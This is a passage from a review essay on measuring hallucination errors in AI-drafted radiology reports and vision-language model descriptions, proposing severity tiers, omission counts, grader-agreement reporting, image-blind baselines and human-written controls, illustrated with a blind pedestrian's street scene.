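Other studies suggest that a draft can also help radiologists catch findings they would have missed. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* describes a test in which five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without drafts from AIRead, the Korean model that did best in Seoul. With the drafts, reading times fell by 14 seconds on average. The systematic review, apparently citing the same study, reports that reading time fell from 34.2 seconds to 19.8 and that sensitivity for a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs) rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. The corresponding author worked for the model's developer.

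Less experienced radiologists may gain more. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists reported on each patient, one editing an AI draft and the other writing unaided, so easier cases can't explain differences in quality. The average quality score was 4.36 with drafts and 4.12 without. The scores also varied less with drafts, which suggests fewer very poor reports. A senior radiologist revised the reports before the hospital used them.

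Average scores can improve even if AI drafts introduce a few dangerous errors. A draft could help radiologists find ten small effusions but lead them to miss one tension pneumothorax, and the average would still rise. Researchers could measure this by giving radiologists drafts with known fabrications and omissions, then counting how many of each remain in the signed reports. A second group would have to report the same scans without a draft, because radiologists also miss findings on their own. The Mayo study couldn't test this because its readers were looking for errors in reports without knowing whether a radiologist or an AI had written them. Sharma and colleagues warn that radiologists who know a draft comes from an AI may approve it too soon and overlook what it leaves out.

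Even a full count of surviving errors would not measure harm to patients. A reader who calls an error critical is predicting what a doctor would do, but the doctor may catch the error at the bedside or already have a CT. The studies at Mayo and Northwestern didn't compare patients' outcomes. The wider literature is no stronger. Huang, Zhu and Ni reviewed 101 studies of AI-written medical reports, judged none to be at low risk of bias, and found the results too dissimilar to combine.

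A randomised trial could assign scans to be reported with or without an AI draft, then count delayed treatments and unnecessary procedures. It would have to be very large to measure the effect on the rarest emergencies. At Northwestern, unexpected pneumothoraces that met the alert criteria and led to a call appeared in about one X-ray in 3,000, so each group would need about 300,000 X-rays to include 100 such cases.

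## What evaluation of general image-and-text models could borrow

General image-and-text models caption photographs, read labels and answer questions about street scenes, and researchers often score their errors with plain counts such as CHAIR and POPE. Radiology offers six practices that could improve on this:

- counting omissions as well as fabrications
- grading errors by the action they would cause
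- publishing how far expert graders agree
- running a baseline that never receives the image
- changing or removing the image
- mixing human-written descriptions into the ones people grade blind

Evaluations of general models already use most of these practices in some form. Grading errors by their consequences is the rarest and the hardest to transfer, because a photograph, unlike a medical scan, seldom comes with a stated purpose to help graders judge how much an error matters.

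### Seven errors in one street scene

Suppose a blind pedestrian stands at a kerb, photographs the street and asks an app what is ahead. The photo shows a red pedestrian signal, a cyclist coming from the left, a number 12 bus at its stop, a café with a green awning and an open trench in the far pavement. The table lists seven of the many errors the app's description could contain and gives each a tier based on what the pedestrian might do next.

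| Error in the description | Type | Likely result | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal is green | attribute error | steps into traffic | dangerous |
| No mention of the cyclist | omission | steps into the cyclist's path | dangerous |
| No mention of the trench | omission | falls in, unless the cane finds the edge | dangerous |
| A barrier blocks the crossing | fabrication | takes a detour | costly |
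| The bus is a number 21 | attribute error | misses the right bus | costly |
| There is a bench outside the café | fabrication | none | harmless |
| The awning is red | attribute error | none | harmless |

CHAIR would detect only the invented bench, because its list of objects doesn't include barriers and it doesn't measure omissions or wrong details. The version that counts captions would give the same score to a description with all seven errors as to one whose only error was the bench.

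Blind pedestrians and the instructors who teach them to travel safely would be the right people to set these tiers, because sighted researchers could easily misjudge what matters. *When More Words Say Less* (2026) cites earlier research that found metrics based on reference descriptions are biased against the preferences of blind and low-vision users.

### Counting what a description leaves out

Researchers disagree about whether a general model should lose marks for omissions. *Patch-wise semantic enrichment via residual rotation for vision-language models* (2026) uses an LLM judge that is instructed not to penalise them. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026) uses a variant of F1 that heavily favours precision, because a faithful caption need not mention every object. A model with a precision of 0.90 that mentions only 30% of the objects tested scores 0.84 on this variant, compared with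 0.45 on ordinary F1. This weighting makes sense for a holiday photo caption, but if a pedestrian is relying on the description, the missing 70% could include a cyclist.

Other benchmarks do count omissions. *OmniCapBench* (2026), which tests descriptions of video with sound, checks the description against the reference and the reference against the description, much as RadFact does, so a model can't score well on both checks by writing very little or by guessing at everything.

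Separate counts matter because a method that reduces one kind of error can increase the other. In *Two Causes, Not One*, Si, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested visual contrastive decoding, a common method for reducing hallucinations that compares the model's word probabilities for the real image with those for a distorted copy, then favours words that the real image makes more likely. In POPE's adversarial setting, the method lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.6% to 79.3% and its F1 from 82.3 to 79.3.

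Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, so accuracy and F1 are enough to calculate both error rates. The model missed about 24% of the present objects before the change and 21% after it. The share of absent objects it reported as present rose from about 9% to 21%. F1 fell by only three points, even though fabrications more than doubled.

Si and colleagues argue that omissions and fabrications have different causes. In one example, a model incorrectly marked a spoon as absent from a photo, although its attention map (which shows how heavily it weighted each part of the image) highlighted the spoon. They conclude that omissions often occur because the model assigns too little confidence to features it has detected. In another example, a model incorrectly identified a sink in a photo of a toilet. They attribute such fabrications to objects often appearing together in the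 training data.

The evidence for separate causes is weaker than the evidence for the trade-off. An attention map shows which region the model weighted, but not whether the model recognised a spoon there. Si and colleagues also found that strengthening attention to the highlighted regions made the model answer yes more often, whether or not the object was present. Anything that makes a model more likely to answer yes will reduce omissions and add fabrications, even if both errors have the same cause.

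*Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) reports the opposite trade-off for most of the existing methods it tested on POPE, which gained precision but lost recall. A researcher who published only precision or only recall could mistake a change in how often a model says yes for an improvement in its vision.

Counting omissions takes more work than counting fabrications, because someone has to decide what a good description should contain. Long lists of expected details also favour wordy models. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) makes this point about a benchmark whose judge checks only whether a caption mentions a given target, since a model that writes more will mention more targets. Detailed descriptions are also harder to check for fabrications. *Omni-Captioner* (2025) acknowledges that a true detail missing from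 the reference is difficult to tell apart from an invented one. Similarly, a real effusion can look fabricated if the radiologist didn't report it.

A shorter list would avoid much of this. For the pedestrian, it could cover the signal, moving vehicles and obstacles on the route, along with pertinent negatives such as the absence of a kerb ramp.

### What existing severity scores measure

*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the radiology approach. Annotators gave each question in its benchmark, UniHall, a risk level from 1 to 5 for the harm a wrong answer could do. A question about the colour of a car, for example, has level 1. The paper's comparison with eleven earlier benchmarks lists none of them as grading risk. UniHall has 2,170 image-question pairs, 900 of them with yes-or-no questions, that test for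 errors about objects, instructions and outside knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues average the question scores, weighting each by the question's risk level. Suppose a model hallucinates on a level 5 question and answers a level 1 question correctly. Its ordinary hallucination rate is 1/2 and its risk-weighted rate is 5/6. If it hallucinates on the level 1 question instead, the risk-weighted rate is 1/6.

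But this risk level is assigned to the question, so every wrong answer to it counts equally. If the pedestrian asks what colour the signal is, answering "green" when the light is red could be fatal, while answering "red" when it is green would delay them by a minute. Assigning a tier to each error, as in CRIMSON or RadMatch, would distinguish these two mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues also compared four ways of scoring an answer with human judgements. The table shows the Pearson correlations.

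| What the score measures | Correlation with people | With risk weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the whole answer, graded 0 to 10 by an LLM | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Whether the answer hallucinates, yes or no | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Share of the answer's claims that are unsupported or contradicted | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Average severity of the answer's claims, graded by an LLM | 0.34 | 0.35 |

The overall severity grade matched human judgments best, and the yes-or-no score did nearly as well. The share of false claims was well behind the severity grade, and the average severity of individual claims did worst. The clearest difference is between scores for a whole answer and averages over its claims. Averages dilute a serious error in a long, mostly correct answer, as the sentence counts at Mayo did.

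The human annotators may not have rated severity. For each of the five models with published figures, the Pearson and rank correlations between annotators are identical, as they would be if ratings could take only two values. If annotators only marked whether an answer contained a hallucination, the results show which score best predicts that mark, but not that people care more about harm than about the number of errors.

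Other researchers use "severity" for something different. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, generated 600 images that each lack a crucial detail, such as a badge with unreadable text or a clock with no legible time. They then asked three models for the missing detail. An LLM judge graded each answer from 1 to 5:

1. a refusal to give the detail
2. a general description without it
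3. a vague or hedged guess
4. a confident, specific invention
5. an elaborate or structured one

This scale measures how confidently a model states a made-up detail. A made-up time of 3:13 gets a 4 whether the clock is in an advertisement or a patient needs it to time a dose of medicine. A hedged "the signal may be green" gets a 3, although it could still lead someone into the road. People are more likely to act on a confident statement, so confidence affects harm, but a confidence score can't replace a measure of the harm itself.

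Speech recognition research has a severity scale based on meaning. For *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked words in transcripts that matched nothing in the recording. GPT-4o mini then graded each hallucination as minor, moderate or severe, depending on how much it changed the meaning. Two of the systems, Parakeet and Canary-1B, hallucinated on almost the same share of recordings, 33.7% and 33.6%. But Parakeet's hallucinations were mainly minor, while more than 38% of Canary-1B's were severe. If the LLM's grades are sound, comparing only the hallucination rates would have missed this difference. The recordings were unusually difficult, so neither rate reflects everyday use.

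Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tries to measure consequences directly in medical advice written for patients. A program searches each answer for phrases that could prompt a risky action, such as an instruction to stop a drug, change a dose or seek emergency care. Each phrase has a weight that Doshi set by hand. The score is:

risk = sum of the weights of the phrases that appear / (1 + log(1 + number of tokens))

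The division stops long answers from scoring high merely because they contain more phrases. It also lowers the score of an answer padded with harmless text.

Doshi tested three versions of FLAN-T5, a family of small text-only models, on 200 invented patient questions. The largest used urgent language, such as advice to go to the emergency room, in 33.5% of its answers, compared with 2.0% for the middle-sized version. That difference could partly reflect better advice. In one sample question, a patient who has had chest tightness and shortness of breath for hours asks whether to wait at home. Telling this patient to go to the emergency room is sensible but raises the risk score, while an answer that offers no guidance scores 0. Doshi says the score doesn't assess whether advice is correct. It can help identify answers that would have large consequences, but assigning a severity tier also requires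 knowing whether the answer is wrong.

### Publishing how far graders agree

General evaluations do report agreement, though not always for the judgement that matters most. Two annotators independently checked each recording in HALAS, and a third settled disagreements. The first two had a high initial kappa of 0.87 for marking hallucinations. For severity, Barański and colleagues report a kappa above 0.79, but this measures agreement between five runs of GPT-4o mini on the same cases, and a model can repeat the same questionable grade in every run.

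This judge may be unreliable. Barański and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to detect hallucinations by comparing transcripts with the correct text, and annotators confirmed only 30.1% of the ones it flagged. Grading a known hallucination is easier than finding one, so the severity grades may be more accurate than this figure suggests. Comparing them with a few hundred human grades would show whether they are.

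In Hong and colleagues' study, people decided whether each answer was a hallucination and resolved disagreements by discussion. People also inspected the LLM's severity grades. Discussion produces cleaner labels, but readers also need to know how often people disagreed beforehand. Zhou and colleagues do report initial agreement, with kappas from 0.55 to 0.73 depending on which model wrote the answers.

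Radiologists agreed much less on significant errors than on errors in general, so a benchmark with severity tiers should report agreement on the tiers separately. Double grading is expensive. The HALAS annotators had 3,611 recordings with seven transcripts each, and assigning two people to each recording takes more than 50,000 readings. A benchmark could save money by having two people grade only a random sample.

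Graders can agree and still be wrong, because they may all overlook the same danger. Five sighted graders might all call the trench a minor omission because they would see it and walk around it. Disagreement can also be informative, so if half the graders call an error dangerous and half call it harmless, the benchmark can publish that split instead of a majority verdict.

### Taking the image away, or changing it

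An image-blind baseline is the easiest of the six practices to adopt, since it requires only another run of the model without the images. Researchers working on general models have known for years that a model can guess some answers from the question alone. VQA v2, a question-answering dataset from 2017, pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers, so a model that ignores the image can't get both right. The mirage results show that newer benchmarks still need an image-blind baseline.

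For free descriptions, the counterpart of radiology's normal template is a fixed text such as "a street with cars, people and shops". This text would be true of many street photos and would fabricate little. An app that scores barely higher than it on a benchmark is of little use to a pedestrian, however low the app's hallucination rate is.

The baseline is easy to misread, though, because some answers are predictable from what usually appears together. A model that correctly reports a crossing next to a pedestrian signal may still have detected both in the image. Removing every question that a blind model can answer would leave mostly unusual scenes, so it is better to keep the questions and publish the gap between the scores with and without the image.

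Several general benchmarks already test grounding more directly by changing the image. Zhou and colleagues list BEAF as one example, which compares a model's answers before and after the change. Their own method, called fuzzing after a software-testing technique, adds distracting backgrounds, degraded copies and misleading text while keeping the correct answer the same. A program learns which combinations cause the most hallucinations.

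Fuzzing raised GPT-5.2's hallucination rate from 27.7% to 38.7%, but lowered it from 85.5% to 22.5% on questions the model should have refused to answer, so the changes did not simply make every task harder. Fuzzing also alters the image and the text together, and lengthens the average prompt from 122 to 2,042 characters. The results show that a model is fragile, but not whether it relied on the image. One row of the results also appears twice, under different models and test conditions, so at least one copy is wrong.

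The image swaps by Lotfinia and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they keep the question the same and include both kinds of change. In the pedestrian example, a tester could photograph the same crossing with the signal red and with it green. The reported colour should change between those two photos but stay the same if only the parked cars differ. Real pairs take time to collect. Editing software can produce pairs faster, but a model might react to traces of the editing.

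Testers also need to know how often a model changes its answer for no good reason. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave text-only models the same multiple-choice questions with small changes to the prompt. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, overall accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point, yet the models changed their answers to more than half the questions. If rewording a question changes answers that often, a changed answer after an image swap means little on its own.

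Ganesh and colleagues add that random and persistent errors cause different kinds of harm. A pedestrian who asks the app twice and hears "red" and then "green" has reason to distrust it. If the app wrongly answers "green" both times, asking again makes the pedestrian more likely to believe it.

### Human-written descriptions as controls

In the blinded comparisons in Seoul and at Mayo, a strict grader would mark down both AI drafts and radiologists' reports. In the 2015 MSCOCO captioning contest, human judges also compared machines with people, deciding whether a machine's caption was at least as good as a person's.

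Grading human-written descriptions as controls would show how many of the street app's errors are avoidable. Suppose graders find a dangerous omission in 10% of the app's descriptions and in 9% of those that careful sighted people wrote from the same photos. Many of the hazards were then probably hard to see, and the remedy may be a wider camera angle. If the human rate is 1%, the model is leaving out hazards that careful people notice in the same photos.

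This practice requires people to write new answers for each benchmark, because existing captions are a poor control. The people who captioned MSCOCO images weren't trying to help anyone cross a road, so they had no reason to mention a trench. The new writers need the same photo, question and instructions as the model. If they are badly paid or rushed, their answers will be worse, and the model will look better than it is.

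Blinding can also fail if the length of a text reveals whether a person or a model wrote it, as may have happened in Seoul. A length limit for both would help. Testers can also ask graders to guess who wrote each description, then publish how often the graders were right.

### Objections to grading by consequence

Many open-ended tasks have no agreed action on which to base a tier. If someone asks for a poem about a beach photo, an invented seagull doesn't affect what they do next. For such tasks, evaluators can keep counting errors rather than grade them by consequence. Tiers are useful where a description guides a decision, as in navigation, reading medicine labels or inspecting a damaged car.

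Even then, the evaluator often doesn't know who is asking. If the café's owner uploads the same street photo to write an advertisement, the colour of the awning matters and the cyclist doesn't. A benchmark can state a user and a purpose for each image, just as a doctor's order gives the reason for a scan. It could also grade each error for several users. Almost any error is dangerous to somebody, so grading each one for the user it could harm most would make nearly all of them count as serious.

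The difficulty is greater for an app in real use, because users may send a photo without explanation. A benchmark's tiers describe harm to the users its designers imagined, so an unexpected use could carry a risk they didn't grade.

LLM-assigned severity may also be arbitrary. *Visual Multi-Agent System* (2025) asks a judge for a whole number from 0 to 100, with bands such as 21–40 for clear but localised hallucinations. It is hard to see why an error would score 55 rather than 58. Three or four tiers, each with a stated action and examples, would reduce this false precision. Researchers could then test the judge with planted errors, as ReEvalMed does for radiology, and compare its grades with those of people who know the task. The tiers would still not be objective, but others could see where they disagree.

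Weighting errors by severity can also hide frequent small fabrications, which may be a sign that a model relies more on patterns from its training than on the image. Averaging can make this worse. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) gives minor, moderate and major errors 1, 2 and 3 points and averages them over a response. A response with one major error scores 3. Adding a minor error lowers the average to 2, so the response looks less severe. Summing the points would avoid this, but many trivial errors could then outweigh a dangerous one, as with FineRadScore.

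The best reply is to publish the counts and the tiers together. Suppose that, over 100 street descriptions, one model invents 60 harmless details and makes no dangerous error, while another invents five harmless details and fails to mention one cyclist. The first model scores better if one missed cyclist counts for more than 55 harmless inventions. A reader who sees only the weighted score can't tell how close the comparison was, or that the first model often invents details.

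Separate figures matter even more if developers train on the score. If the score ignores harmless errors, as GREEN does, training would not discourage a street app from inventing benches. Its developers could reject any new version that invents more details than the last, even if its severity score improves. They could also swap the photos to find out what leads the app to invent benches. If it reports a bench on every street with a café, it may also report a green signal at every crossing where people are walking.
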